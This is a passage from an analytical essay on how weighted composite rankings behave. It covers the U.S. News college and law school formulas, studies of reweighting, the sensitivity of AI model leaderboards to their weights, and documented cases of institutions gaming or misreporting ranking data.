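By this calculation, reputation had about three times the influence of test scores, roughly in line with the weights. But test scores tied with the graduation rate as the best single predictor of a college's total, and the average SAT score alone could have predicted the ranking very well despite its modest weight.

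The last row shows a larger mismatch. U.S. News gave a 5% weight to whether a college graduated more students than predicted, which comes closer than most of the measures to describing the college's own contribution. But colleges that did well on it tended to do slightly worse on several other measures, and it accounted for almost none of the differences in colleges' total scores.

A college that raised its test scores by one standard deviation by admitting stronger students would have directly added 0.075 to its weighted total, compared with 0.25 for the same rise in reputation. Webster and Mare argue that the indirect gains could be large, because stronger students are more likely to stay and graduate, and a better reputation and more alumni gifts may follow. If every other measure rose by as much as its correlation with test scores suggests, the total gain would be about 0.63, over eight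 times the direct gain. The real figure is probably well below that, because old and wealthy universities have high test scores, spending and reputation together, and a poorer college would not acquire the rest by changing whom it admits.

### What a higher place costs a college

Another way to test a formula is to rebuild it and change one figure at a time. Gnolek, Falciano and Kuncl (2014) did this for the 2012 edition in *Modeling Change and Variation in U.S. News & World Report College Rankings* (*Research in Higher Education*). They collected or estimated all 16 components for 268 national universities, then standardised and weighted them as U.S. News does. Their results were within four places of the published rank for every university.

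They then asked how much the University of Rochester, ranked in the mid-30s, would have had to improve a single component to rise one place if no other university changed.

| Component, 2012 edition | Weight | Rochester's figure | Figure needed to rise one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation rate | 16% | 84% | 86% |
| Reputation among administrators | 15% | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Spending per student | 10% | $73,923 | $81,323 |
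| Median SAT score | 7.5% | about 1,300 | about 1,400 |
| Share of alumni who give | 5% | 17% | 20% |
| First-year retention | 4% | 96% | not possible |
| Acceptance rate | 1.5% | 38% | 8% |

This puts the supposed dominance of test scores in perspective. A university would have had to raise its median SAT score by 100 points to gain one place, if nothing else improved with it. Persuading another 3% of alumni to make a donation looks much easier, despite the lower weight. Retention could not help at all, because 96% of Rochester's first-year students already returned and there was too little room above that. (Alumni giving and the acceptance rate are no longer in the formula, so these exact trade-offs are out of date.)

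To study what Rochester would need to reach the top 20, Gnolek and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which every university's figures varied around their usual values and Rochester started from improved ones. Rochester most often ranked 20th if, among other changes, it graduated 90% of its students, raised its median SAT score by about 80 points, paid its faculty $10,000 more and spent $12,000 more per student. The faculty pay and student spending increases alone would have cost over $112 million a year. Its reputation score among administrators also had to rise from 3.4 to 4.2, an increase of more than six times the score's year-to-year standard deviation. With every improvement except the one in reputation, Rochester typically ranked between 25th and 30th.

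Many smaller changes in rank mean little. Gnolek and colleagues compared the yearly ranks of 130 universities with each university's own ten-year average. They advise treating changes of up to two places as noise for most of the top 40, and raising that limit to four or more places further down the list. Their method would also count a real but short-lived improvement as noise. Even so, a college that spends money to gain one or two places usually can't tell from the next list whether the money had any effect. Applicants can't distinguish chance gains from real improvements either, so both may attract the same number of them.

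The way U.S. News numbers ties adds to the apparent movement. When colleges tie, it skips the following numbers, so if ten colleges share 50th place, the next is 60th. Rudawsky (2026), in *Understanding Ranking Volatility*, compared the 2025 and 2026 editions, which used the same weights. Some universities moved dozens of places, up to 75, but none moved more than six steps when Rudawsky counted each group of tied colleges as one step. Part of the difference arises because there are far fewer steps than colleges. But 112 universities stayed on the same step and still changed rank, and 21 of them dropped ten places or more.

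### Leaders that depend on the weights

Other researchers have kept the data fixed and changed the weights, the reverse of what Gnolek and colleagues did. Science News' *Rating the rankings* describes an analysis of U.S. News's own figures in which Penn State, Princeton, Johns Hopkins, Harvard and Notre Dame could each come first, depending on the priorities behind the weights. Dasdan, Van Lare and Zivaljevic (2020), in *How Reliable are University Rankings?*, also found that many universities could reach first place, using eleven measures for 609 universities from 1995. Their program took only seconds to find weights that put a chosen university first, where such weights existed. Some universities could not reach first place under any weights. For example, a university that trails a rival on every measure stays behind it whatever the weights are.

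AI leaderboards can be just as sensitive. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models by their average score on six benchmarks. Two of the six, BBH (reasoning problems) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions), ranked the 4,576 models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Sha and Zhao also calculated how many independent signals the six scores contained. The result was 1.7, on a scale where 1 means a single factor explains all the scores and 6 means they vary equally and independently.

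Dropping MMLU-Pro should then make little difference to the ranking, and overall it made little. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places, which is possible because thousands of models had similar scores.

Sha and Zhao next replaced the equal weights with 10,000 random sets. The leader changed in 38% of trials when every possible set of weights was equally likely, and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of trials when they drew only weights close to equal, and in 63% when they drew very uneven weights. The original leader came 441st on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, so any formula that gave mathematics a heavy weight would have favoured another model.

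Sha and Zhao regard the overlap between BBH and MMLU-Pro as double counting, which it is for a reader who wants a balanced average. The overlap may have a better effect on incentives if the two tests measure the same ability. Real improvement would then raise both scores, as with the homework and the test in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, while training for the questions of one test would raise only that score, which has a weight of one sixth. If Hugging Face merged the two into a single test with a weight of one third, the same gain from training for its questions would raise the average twice as much.

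Opposed tests cause a different difficulty. Sha and Zhao proved that if two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, no positive weights can give a total of the two whose correlation with both is higher than

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

In a subset of 188 well-known models, MATH and a test of multistep reasoning called MuSR had a correlation of −0.64, so the limit was 0.42 and a total of the two would be a weak guide to at least one of them. Across all 4,576 models the correlation was about +0.5, largely because bigger models tend to do better on both. A formula that summarises a broad field well may therefore poorly summarise the models a particular buyer is choosing between.

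### Rankings that survive reweighting

StoreBench's ranking, by contrast, changed little under the two other weightings tested. Raghuvanshi and colleagues recalculated it with weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, and again with business results alone. The same four models stayed on top in the same order, and the same model stayed last. Only the fifth and sixth models swapped places, when reliability got more weight.

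Three weightings are a small sample, but the published averages show that testing more would not have changed the top four. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the leader, had the best average on both business and reliability. Claude Opus 4.8 came second on both, Claude Fable 5 third and Qwen3.8-Max fourth. Because continuity was the same for every model, any weights that count business or reliability at all produce the same top four. If business and reliability had different leaders, changing the weights could change which model ranks first.

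Several smaller AI rankings fall between these cases. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through behavioural experiments, produced the same order under four sets of weights, although second to fourth place depended on which sessions were counted. *FinTrace* (2026), which ranks models on financial tasks, kept the same top three when any one measure was dropped. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests whether models adjust how they express certainty, had the same top four under every combined formula it tested, but the order within the top three depended on the weights. Each ranking's creators chose which alternatives to test, so a hostile critic choosing them might have found less stability. The pattern is still plausible, because reweighting seldom turns a weak model into a leader in a small field but can easily reorder models with nearly equal scores.

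### Moving weight within the Artificial Analysis index

The top two models in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index are Claude Opus 5.5, with a score of 58, and GPT-6 Astra, with 57. No model leads on all nine tests. Artificial Analysis could remove FrontierCode and give its 15 points of weight to Terminal-Bench-Science.

| Model | FrontierCode score | Terminal-Bench-Science score | Change in index points | New total |
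|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% | 59% | (59 − 46) × 0.15 = +1.95 | 59.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42% | 63% | (63 − 42) × 0.15 = +3.15 | 60.15 |

The change would shift the gap by 1.2 points and put GPT-6 Astra in first place by 0.2. Under the current weights the two tests cancel out, because each model leads by four percentage points on one of them. The same change would put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 30 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 instead of 26, which would hardly matter to a buyer comparing those two.

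Artificial Analysis publishes rounded scores, so the reversal is likely but not certain. A lead of 58 to 57 could be anywhere from just above zero to just under two points, and because the four test scores are also rounded, the shift could be between 0.9 and 1.5. As Raschka notes in *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), outsiders can't rebuild the exact totals from the published results, because the frozen AA-Briefcase rating in the index can differ from the current one on the model's page.

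The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the rounding. In an equal-weight average, the benchmark with the fewest items contributes most of the chance variation, as *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) notes for the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In the Artificial Analysis index, Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks. If we treat them as a sample of the science tasks its creators might have chosen, a score of 59% has a standard error of up to 5.9 percentage points, which contributes up to 0.9 index points at a weight of 15%. HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions and a weight of 10%, contributes about 0.15 index points. Doubling the science test's weight would raise its contribution to as much as 1.8 index points, nine times the lead that GPT-6 Astra would gain from the change.

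## Observed conduct of colleges and law schools under the formula

Colleges have a reason to work on their rank only if people outside the college act on it. Researchers have tested whether applicants do, because colleges publish their number of applicants, acceptance rate, and yield (the share of accepted applicants who enrol).

### What a change of rank does to applications

Monks and Ehrenberg (1999), in *The Impact of U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, followed 30 highly ranked private institutions through 11 admission years. They used a fixed-effects regression, which compares each college with itself in other years and so removes the effect of lasting advantages such as a famous name. When a college fell by one place, its acceptance rate rose by about 0.4 percentage points the next year and its yield fell by 0.17 points. Its entrants' average SAT score also fell, by about 2.5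 points for a drop from first place to second and by less for a drop from a slightly lower rank.

Cornell's rise from 14th to 6th in the autumn of 1998, just after the period Monks and Ehrenberg studied, provided a check on their estimates. The estimates implied that Cornell's acceptance rate would fall by about 3 percentage points, its yield would rise by 1 point and its SAT scores would rise by about 8 points. A senior administrator told Monks and Ehrenberg that the actual changes were at least as large.

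Monks and Ehrenberg also found that colleges that fell in the ranking left their published tuition unchanged but offered larger grants to attract students on financial aid. After a fall of ten places, the average price these students paid dropped by about 4%. "We do not find huge effects, but we find a consistent story," Monks told Education Week (2000).

Meredith (2004) used a wider sample of public and private universities from the whole list between 1990 and 1999, excluding liberal arts colleges. U.S. News sorted universities into four tiers in those years. According to the summary in Bowman and Bastedo's *Getting on the Front Page* (2009), universities in the lower three tiers accepted a larger share of their applicants than those in the bottom half of the first tier, and fewer of their entrants came from the top tenth of their high-school class. The effects were generally larger at public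 universities. But rank had no significant effect on SAT scores, and at private universities a lower tier was associated with higher scores. Bowman and Bastedo attribute some of this inconsistency to changes in the format of the list and in the scale of the SAT.

Their own study covers the 56 national universities and 56 liberal arts colleges that appeared on the front page of the rankings, usually the top 50, between 1997 and 2004. They too compared each institution with itself, and they allowed for changes in tuition, spending and the make-up of the student body. Moving onto the front page lowered a college's acceptance rate by 3.6 percentage points. Among liberal arts colleges, applications also rose by 9.6%. Within the top 25 national universities, each place gained added about 1.5% to applications and 2 points to SAT scores, while among those ranked 26th to 50th a change of place had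 no significant effect. Only nine national universities moved on or off the front page, so the estimate of the front-page effect for that group is unreliable.

To test whether applicants respond to rank itself or to improvements in a college, *Perceptions of Institutional Quality* (Meyer, Hanson and Hickman, 2017) compared colleges just inside and just outside the U.S. News top 50 from 2004 to 2013. Colleges just outside received 2% to 6% fewer applications, although overall U.S. News scores didn't drop at that line. The line was also a page break in the printed guide, and the effect was stronger in the earlier years, when more students relied on that guide.

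Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, separated rank from quality in another way, by using changes in the U.S. News method that moved colleges up or down the list when the colleges themselves hadn't changed. They estimated that each place gained brought about 1% more applications. For colleges that U.S. News listed alphabetically, the underlying ranking had no effect on applications, even though readers could see the data and the method. Applicants seem to respond to the number beside the name and pay little attention to the measures behind it.

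All these studies measure how applicants respond to rank, but not how colleges respond to weights. They show that a college near the top benefits from rising in rank, whichever component raises it. In the 1990s, a rise also helped a college rise further, because more applicants could make it more selective, and student selectivity had a weight of 15% in the 1997 formula.

### Three ways to improve a figure

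A college that wants a better figure can improve what the figure measures, raise the figure without improving that, or report a false figure.

Colleges could raise their class-size score in all three ways. The 1997 formula included the share of classes with fewer than 20 students. A college could raise that share by hiring more teachers, which would be a real improvement. It could also move students between classes. Suppose two classes have 22 and 38 students, so neither counts as small. If the college moves three students from the first class to the second, the classes have 19 and 41, and half of them now count as small. The average class still has 30 students, but the average student is in a class of about 34 instead of 32, because more students are in the larger class. A college could also do neither and falsely report that most of its classes were small.

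Alumni giving is less clear-cut. A ranker might treat the share of graduates who donate as a sign of how satisfied they are with their education. Monks and Ehrenberg point out that a college could raise this share by hiring more fundraisers, even if the extra donations didn't cover the fundraisers' pay. The donations would be real, but the graduates would be no more satisfied. They also mention that Cornell, where Ehrenberg worked, took steps to improve its rank that had no effect on its academic quality.

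### Law schools and the median test score

The fullest evidence on conduct comes from law schools. U.S. News ranks them separately from colleges, using a different formula. Its list dominates the field, as Sauder and Lancaster (2006) note in *Do Rankings Matter*. A law school that does badly on it can't easily point applicants to a rival list.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder spent years interviewing people who run law schools, and published an article about the rankings in 2007 and a book, *Engines of Anxiety*, in 2016. The book draws on more than 200 in-depth interviews with law students, deans and other administrators, according to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation. For a paper published between the two, they interviewed deans and administrators at 75 law schools about how the rankings affected their work, talked with dozens of prospective students and analysed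 15 years of admissions data. Inside Higher Ed noted that some deans who avoid discussing the rankings in public spoke to them anonymously, which makes candid answers more likely.

Many of the accounts concerned the LSAT, the law school admission test. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, admissions officers described pressure to prefer applicants with high scores over those with lower scores but better credentials otherwise. Higher Ed Dive reports that the scores counted for 12.5% of the formula and reputation among other law schools for 25%. Yet deans worked hardest on the scores. That fits the rule that effort goes where the weight multiplied by the gain is highest, because a law school admits a new class every year, while its reputation can take a decade to change.

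U.S. News used the median score of the entering class, which is easier to raise than the average. A hypothetical law school that enrols 201 students and wants to raise its median from 160 to 161 needs 101 entrants with scores of 161 or more. For this target, a score of 161 counts the same as 175, and 145 counts the same as 160. If the school already expects 91 entrants at or above 161, it can reach its target by offering scholarships to ten more such applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere and rejecting ten with lower scores.

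Money spent this way goes to applicants for their scores, not their need. According to Higher Ed Dive's summary of the interviews, the result is more aid for wealthier white and Asian applicants and fewer Black and Latino students. Law schools valued the LSAT before U.S. News ranked them and would want able students anyway, so the ranking may not be the only cause. But wanting able students wouldn't by itself explain why one point just above the median should be worth a scholarship.

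Other tactics in the book depend on who counts towards the median. Students who transfer in after their first year are not counted, so a law school can reject an applicant with a low score, later accept a similar student from a lower-ranked school, and collect that student's tuition. For years U.S. News also left out part-time students, and some schools moved applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes. Some schools also encouraged applications from people they expected to reject, which made the schools look more selective. One administrator described a conflict between what seemed best for the student and what was best for the numbers.

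Career-services directors told Espeland and Sauder that they, too, felt pressure to improve the rank. The formula gives credit for the share of graduates who have jobs. Staff can raise the reported share by helping graduates find work or by tracking down those who found work without their help and never answered the school's survey. Tracking down graduates makes the figure more accurate, but it takes time away from helping others find work.

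A law school that uses scholarships to attract applicants with high scores may well benefit, but the supply of these applicants is the same whatever the schools do, so if one school attracts ten more, other schools lose ten. Scholarships can redistribute these students without anyone learning more law. The same objection applies to a college that raises its SAT average through recruitment, but not to a programme that helps students finish their degrees, which can raise the number of graduates everywhere.

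The interviews can't establish how common each tactic was or how much of it the weights caused. A dean who dislikes the rankings has some reason to blame them for decisions the school would have made anyway. Still, the tactics closely match details of the formula, such as the use of a median and the exclusion of part-time students, and several are hard to explain any other way.

Fourteen law schools eventually announced that they would leave the ranking, and Yale complained that the formula counted against programmes that support economic diversity and careers in public service (Kane and French, 2023, *The 2023 U.S. News & World Report Task Force Findings*). U.S. News generally continues to rank institutions that don't supply data.

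### Washington State University goes through the formula

Kane and French led a task force at Washington State University, whose rank had just fallen from 179th to 212th. The president and the provost asked the task force to find out why and what could be done. Its seven members, including the vice president for marketing, went through the formula measure by measure from June to September 2023. Few universities publish this kind of analysis, so this one gives an unusual view of how administrators think about the weights.

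| Measure | What the task force found | What it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Peer assessment | Stable at about 3.1 out of 5; presidents in the West gave 3.4, those in the North 2.6 | Direct publicity at the people who fill in the survey, especially where ratings had fallen |
| Graduation and retention | Graduation rate down 1.2% | Spend more on retention, advising and faster completion of degrees |
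| Faculty salaries | Reported average down 8.5% after a change in who counted | Reduce pay gaps with other universities and watch for changes in reporting |
| Class size | 411th on this measure | Nothing specific; U.S. News was about to drop it |
| Entrants' test scores | The university didn't require a test | No action |
| High-school class rank | No data, because Washington's high schools don't have to rank students | Nothing specific; U.S. News was about to drop it |

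The task force chose graduation and retention because they were among the most heavily weighted measures in the formula and because helping students finish was already part of the university's mission. It added that finishing sooner might reduce students' debt, which the formula also counted. It also recommended paying faculty more and recruiting and keeping productive researchers, partly because this might improve the university's reputation. These would be real changes, though higher pay does not guarantee better teaching.

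Peer assessment attracted attention because it had a weight of 20% and the task force thought a university could influence it. The university had run a marketing campaign in 2008, and its score rose by about 0.1 points in each of the next two years for which the task force gives figures, 2010 and 2011. Such publicity could correct an outdated opinion of a university that has improved, but it could also raise the score of one that hasn't. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the rise, and a much larger rise would be needed to change the university's rank substantially. Using an older model of the formula, the task force calculated that a full extra point on the five-point scale would have raised the university by 20 to 22 places.

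Washington State fell from 66th to 201st on the faculty salary measure within a year, although nobody's pay had been cut. It had previously reported the pay of its tenure-track faculty, and the average fell when it included teachers on other career tracks. Universities with similar pay may report quite different averages if they classify their staff differently, so these choices can affect the ranking even when everyone reports honestly.

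Washington State stopped reporting high-school class rank, which had a weight of 2% in the formula, because many high schools no longer supplied it. U.S. News then penalized the university by assigning it a value one standard deviation below the average. Some other universities in the state avoided the penalty by asking students for their class rank and reporting the answers, which nobody could verify.

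The task force did not recommend maximising the rank. It warned that spending on a ranking measure takes money from other parts of the university's mission, and that U.S. News changes its formula so often that a long campaign to raise the rank would be risky. It found no conclusive evidence that the rank affected the university's first-year enrolment, which had grown for several years while the rank slipped. This doesn't contradict the studies of applicants, which found the strongest effects near the top of the list, but it suggests that the pressure on a university around 200th place comes at least partly from alumni, faculty and its own leaders.

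Universities don't necessarily act on recommendations about their rankings. Washington State had also reviewed its rankings in 2012, 2015 and 2020, but its 2023 task force could not establish how far the university had followed the 2012 advice. The university fell from 128th in the 2014 edition to 212th in the 2023 edition. Part of the most recent drop occurred because U.S. News had added 49 universities to the list, ten of which ranked above Washington State.

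### False figures at Columbia and elsewhere

Columbia University ranked second among national universities in the 2022 edition. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, doubted the data behind that position. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, he checked Columbia's reported figures on class size, professors' degrees, full-time faculty and the student-faculty ratio against other sources, and concluded that several were "inaccurate, dubious, or highly misleading".

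Columbia had reported that 83% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, according to Jonathan Stempel of Reuters. In September 2022 it corrected the figure to about 57%. It had also overstated how many of its full-time professors held a doctorate or the equivalent. In the 2023 edition, class size counted for 8% of the score and professors' degrees for 3%, according to Kane and French. Columbia fell to 18th place, as Pesquisa FAPESP's *Columbia University drops in rankings after correcting inaccurate data* reported. Other data also changed between the two editions, so the 16-place drop is only a rough guide to how much the false figures had raised its rank.

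The university said it regretted the deficiencies in its reporting, which leaves open whether anyone inflated the figures on purpose. Students sued, arguing that the false data had persuaded them to enrol and had let Columbia overcharge them. TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025) traces the lawsuit to Thaddeus's findings. Columbia agreed to pay $9 million under a preliminary settlement filed on 30 June 2025, which still needed a judge's approval, according to Reuters' *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit over US News college ranking* (2025). The settlement covered about 22,000 people who had been undergraduates between 2016 and 2022, so the sum comes to roughly $400 each before lawyers' fees.

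The University of Oklahoma lost its rank in 2019 after admitting that it had inflated its alumni giving rate, which had a weight of 5%, for about 20 years. For the 2019 edition, it reported 14% when the correct figure was 9.7%. At Claremont McKenna, a liberal arts college in California, an admissions official exaggerated entrants' SAT scores for several years, usually by 10 to 20 points, until the college disclosed it in 2012. Test scores then had a weight of 7.5%. Kane and French also list Boston University, Temple University and Bowling Green State University among institutions that have admitted supplying inaccurate or false data.

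Some of these exaggerations probably did little to improve a school's rank. Gnolek and colleagues calculated that the University of Rochester would need about 3 more percentage points of alumni giving or 100 more SAT points to rise one place. By that estimate, Oklahoma's false figure would have raised it one or two places and Claremont McKenna's would not have raised it at all, although the gaps between competitors may have been smaller at those schools' positions in the ranking. The people responsible may have overestimated the effect. They may also have wanted an impressive figure because applicants and trustees look at the SAT average as well as the rank.

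In all three cases the false figure came from the institution's own count and had a fairly small weight. Graduation rates have a much larger weight, but colleges also report them to the federal government, and other institutions supply the reputation scores. So the temptation to falsify a figure may depend more on who can check it than on its weight. Three known cases can't establish this, particularly since they exclude any false reports that went undetected.

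It is hard to say how many other schools have supplied wrong data. U.S. News has said that fewer than 0.1% of ranked schools report having done so, but that rate counts only schools that report themselves. In 2022 dozens of institutions had to update more than 100 figures after U.S. News had collected them. Kane and French say that U.S. News removes the rank of an institution that asks to correct its data, whereas the federal database gives colleges a year to make corrections without such a penalty. A college that finds an old error therefore has a reason not to report it. Columbia's errors became public because a professor who had no part in the reporting checked the figures.

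### Whether the pressure did any good

Defenders of the ranking can point out that its formula rewards colleges for retaining and graduating students. In the 2023 edition, graduation and retention rates had a combined weight of 22%, and another 8% depended on whether a college graduated more students than U.S. News predicted. Even a president who cares only about prestige therefore has a reason to pay for advisers and tutors. Ehrenberg, though often critical of the ranking, accepts in *Reaching for the Brass Ring* that a step taken to improve a rank may also make educational sense. Washington State's plan to spend more on retention is such a step, and it would benefit students whatever the motive.

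There is little evidence that the formula's heavy weight on graduation has led many colleges to graduate more students. Washington State University's reviews in 2012 and 2015 named retention and graduation as areas to work on, yet its rank on the measure comparing actual with predicted graduation rates fell from 67th in the 2014 edition to 359th in 2023. The university might have done even worse without that attention, and other universities might have done better because of it. This one case therefore doesn't refute the formula's defenders, but it makes it hard to assume that weighting graduation heavily produces more graduates.

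A college can also raise its graduation rate by admitting more students from wealthier families, who are more likely to graduate wherever they enrol. The formula also compares the graduation rate with a predicted rate to correct for such differences, but in 2023 this comparison had little more than a third of the weight of the uncorrected rates. Politico's *How U.S. News College Rankings Promote Economic Inequality on Campus* draws on interviews with more than 20 current and former college presidents, administrators and federal officials. All of them regarded the lack of economic diversity as a critical problem, and many blamed the ranking. College leaders have an interest in blaming someone else because they decide whom to admit, but their account agrees with what law-school administrators told Espeland and Sauder about scholarships.

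The useful responses are also the hardest to attribute to U.S. News. A college would have reasons to work on retention even without a ranking, because it loses tuition whenever a student drops out and its staff presumably want students to succeed. The scholarship for an applicant one point above the median, however, has few explanations other than the ranking. Observed conduct is therefore better evidence of the formula's distortions than of its benefits. A fair test of the defenders' claim would need a case in which the weight on graduation changed while a college's other reasons for caring about graduation stayed the same.

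## Natural experiments: what colleges did when the weights changed

A college's wealth, location and ambitions change little in the weeks before and after U.S. News revises its formula. If colleges then shift their effort towards the components that gained weight, the new formula is a likely cause.

Colleges also change for reasons unrelated to the formula, so an analyst needs a comparison group:

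effect of the new weight = change at colleges it affects − change at similar colleges it doesn't affect

Comparison groups are scarce because U.S. News applies a new formula to every college in a category on the same day. An analyst has to find colleges that had little to gain or lose from the change, or compare a measure that counts in the ranking with a similar one that doesn't.

A response can also take years to show. In September 2018 U.S. News added two measures of how well colleges graduate Pell Grant recipients. Its press release, *Newest edition includes data on social mobility and drops acceptance rates* (2018), credited the University of California's rise to its record with low-income students. But those students had entered college in 2011, according to WTOP's *What's New in the 2019 U.S. News Best Colleges Rankings* (2018), so the new measures rewarded work the university had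 already done. A college that responded by recruiting more low-income students for the autumn of 2019 had to wait until 2025 for their six-year graduation rate. In 2019 U.S. News also began averaging two entering classes, according to WTOP's *What changed in how the 2020 U.S. News Best Colleges rankings* (2019). This further delays the full effect of any improvement.

### How the college formula has changed

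U.S. News has gradually moved weight from the students a college admits to what happens to them afterwards. *U.S. News College Rankings Focus More on Outcomes* (Adams, 2013) described an early step, and Georgetown University summarised the changes made to add graduates' debt to the formula. Each edition is named for the following year, so the 2019 edition came out in September 2018.

| Edition | Lost weight | Gained weight |
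|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Yield, removed | |
| 2014 | Measures of entrants, from 15% to 12.5% in total; high-school class rank, halved | Graduation and retention; test scores |
| 2019 | Acceptance rate (1.25%), removed | Two measures of Pell recipients' graduation, 5% together |
| 2021 | Test scores and class rank, by 3 points together; alumni giving, by 2 points | Two measures of graduates' debt |
| 2024 | Class size (8%), professors' degrees (3%), alumni giving (3%) and class rank (2%), all removed | Graduating students from different backgrounds |

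Most of these weight changes are small, and several components changed at once, so it is hard to link a later change in colleges' behavior to any one weight.

### Acceptance rates after 2018

A college can lower its acceptance rate without enrolling different students. It can advertise to people it will probably reject, or it can fill more places by early decision, in which applicants promise to enrol if accepted. Suppose a college has 20,000 applicants for 1,000 places, and 40% of those it accepts enrol. It has to accept 2,500 people, or 12.5% of applicants. If it fills half its places by early decision, it needs about 500 early offers and 1,250 regular ones, and its acceptance rate falls to 8.75%. Its yield rises from 40% to 57%, so until the 2004 edition early decision improved two components of the ranking at once.

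If colleges used these tactics because of the weight on the acceptance rate, they should have used them less after September 2018. The most selective colleges did not become easier to enter. Harvard accepted between 4.5% and 5% of its applicants each year from 2018 to 2020, and 3.4% in 2021, when it no longer required test scores.

The pandemic leaves little time to look for an effect. Colleges chose only two entering classes, those of 2019 and 2020, between the formula change and the spring of 2020. Many then stopped requiring the SAT or ACT, which encouraged students with low scores to apply to colleges they would once have ruled out. Applications rose and acceptance rates fell for a reason unrelated to U.S. News.

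The weight was also too small for us to learn much from its removal. Gnolek and colleagues estimated that even with the weight at 1.5%, Rochester needed an acceptance rate of 8% to rise one place. A college that understood the formula would have put almost no effort into this component. So the lack of a reversal is weak evidence that weights in general have no effect, though it suggests that this weight was not what kept colleges chasing applicants.

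Colleges had reasons besides the acceptance-rate weight to seek more applicants and use early decision. A low acceptance rate looks impressive whether or not it enters a formula. More applicants also give a college more high scorers to choose from, and test scores still counted toward its rank. With early decision, a college knows sooner how much tuition it will collect. Shared application forms also let students apply to more colleges with little extra work, which tends to lower acceptance rates even if no college recruits harder.

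To separate these causes, a formal study would need colleges that were subject to the other causes but were still ranked with the old weight. Law schools come closest, because U.S. News still gives acceptance rate a 1% weight in their rankings, but their applicant numbers follow the market for lawyers.

Under the new formula, Rice University slipped from a tie for 14th to a tie for 16th that September. Its president, David Leebron, said that the difference didn't matter but that he would examine the causes (Kanemitsu, 2018, *Rice drops two in US News rankings*).

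### When part-time law students began to count

In 2009, U.S. News closed the part-time loophole in its law school ranking. Bill Henderson, then a law professor at Indiana University, had compared enrolment at 174 accredited law schools in 1991 and 2006. Part-time enrolment had grown by 1,343 students, or 23.3%, while full-time enrolment had fallen by 185, according to TaxProf Blog's *Henderson* (2008). Henderson thought schools had shunted "quite a few" students into part-time programmes to improve their ranking, though demand from working adults might explain some of the growth.

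In 2008 U.S. News proposed to include part-time students in the median LSAT scores and undergraduate grades it used to rank law schools. These medians together made up 22.5% of the formula. TaxProf Blog (2008) reported deans' warnings that some schools would drop their part-time programmes to protect their rank, and Henderson predicted the same.

The published weights stayed the same, but for the newly counted students the change was like a rise in weight from zero. Suppose a school enrols 300 full-time students and 100 evening students, and the evening students all score below the top two thirds of the full-time class. When only full-time students count, the median is the score that half of them reach. When all 400 count, the median drops to the score that two thirds of the full-time students reach. If the school then admits only 40 evening students, the median rises to the score that 57%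 of the full-time students reach, without any improvement in teaching.

George Washington University's law school had an evening programme and ranked 20th. In September 2008 the university's student newspaper, The GW Hatchet (2008), reported that Anne Richard, the law school's associate dean for admissions, had said no change in the ranking method would hurt the programme. In April 2009 the school fell to 28th. By October another dean, Greg Maggs, was telling alumni that the school had dealt with the problem "in a very simple way", by taking fewer evening students, according to The GW Hatchet's *Law school drop in ranking prompts admissions change* (2009). The article describes the cut as significant but gives no enrolment figures.

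The school returned to 20th in 2010 and stayed there for the next two years, according to The GW Hatchet's *Graduate programs see mixed results in U.S. News rankings* (2012). The smaller evening intake probably helped, but hiring six professors may have helped too, since Maggs blamed part of the fall on the school's student-faculty ratio.

The five other top-50 schools with part-time programmes provide a rough comparison. The GW Hatchet reported at the time that Fordham and George Mason fell three places, Maryland fell one, Georgetown stayed where it was and American rose one. Since counting part-time students hurt some schools much more than others, a researcher could test whether the schools that fell furthest later made the largest cuts to their evening classes.

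National enrolment would be a poor substitute for that comparison, because a slump in legal education began soon afterwards. Tipping the Scales' *Law School Enrollment Drops…Again* (2014) reported that first-year enrolment fell by 27.7% between 2010 and 2014. Evening programmes also had their own problems. Pace and Hofstra closed theirs, citing falling enrolment, according to ABA Journal's *Some NY Law Schools Cut Night Classes Because of Declining Enrollment*. Pace explained that employers were paying less towards their workers' law degrees.

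At George Washington, however, we have a dean's account of the cause. Maggs gave it while explaining a recovery plan to alumni, and he had no obvious reason to invent a motive that made the school look preoccupied with its rank.

### The law school formula of 2023

In November 2022 Yale and Harvard announced that their law schools would leave the ranking, and others followed. In early January U.S. News wrote to law deans, conceding much of their criticism and promising to put less weight on reputation and more on outcomes such as the share of graduates who pass the bar exam. TaxProf Blog's *Methodology Changes In The New 2024 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2023) set out the old and new weights that May.

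| Component, law schools | Old weight | Weight from May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment ten months after graduation | 14% | 33% |
| Employment at graduation | 4% | 0% |
| Bar passage at the first attempt | 3% | 18% |
| Bar passage within two years | 0% | 7% |
| Graduates' debt (two measures) | 5% | 0% |
| Reputation among law schools | 25% | 12.5% |
| Reputation among lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
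| Median LSAT score | 11.25% | 5% |
| Median undergraduate grades | 8.75% | 4% |
| Acceptance rate | 1% | 1% |
| Students per teacher and per librarian | 3% | 7% |
| Spending and financial aid per student | 10% | 0% |

This change is far larger than the removal of the college acceptance rate. Under the old formula, a one-standard-deviation rise in the median LSAT score was worth 3.75 times as much as the same rise in first-time bar passage. Under the new formula, it is worth 0.28 times as much. A school that had been using scholarships to attract students with high scores should now care more about whether its weakest students pass the bar.

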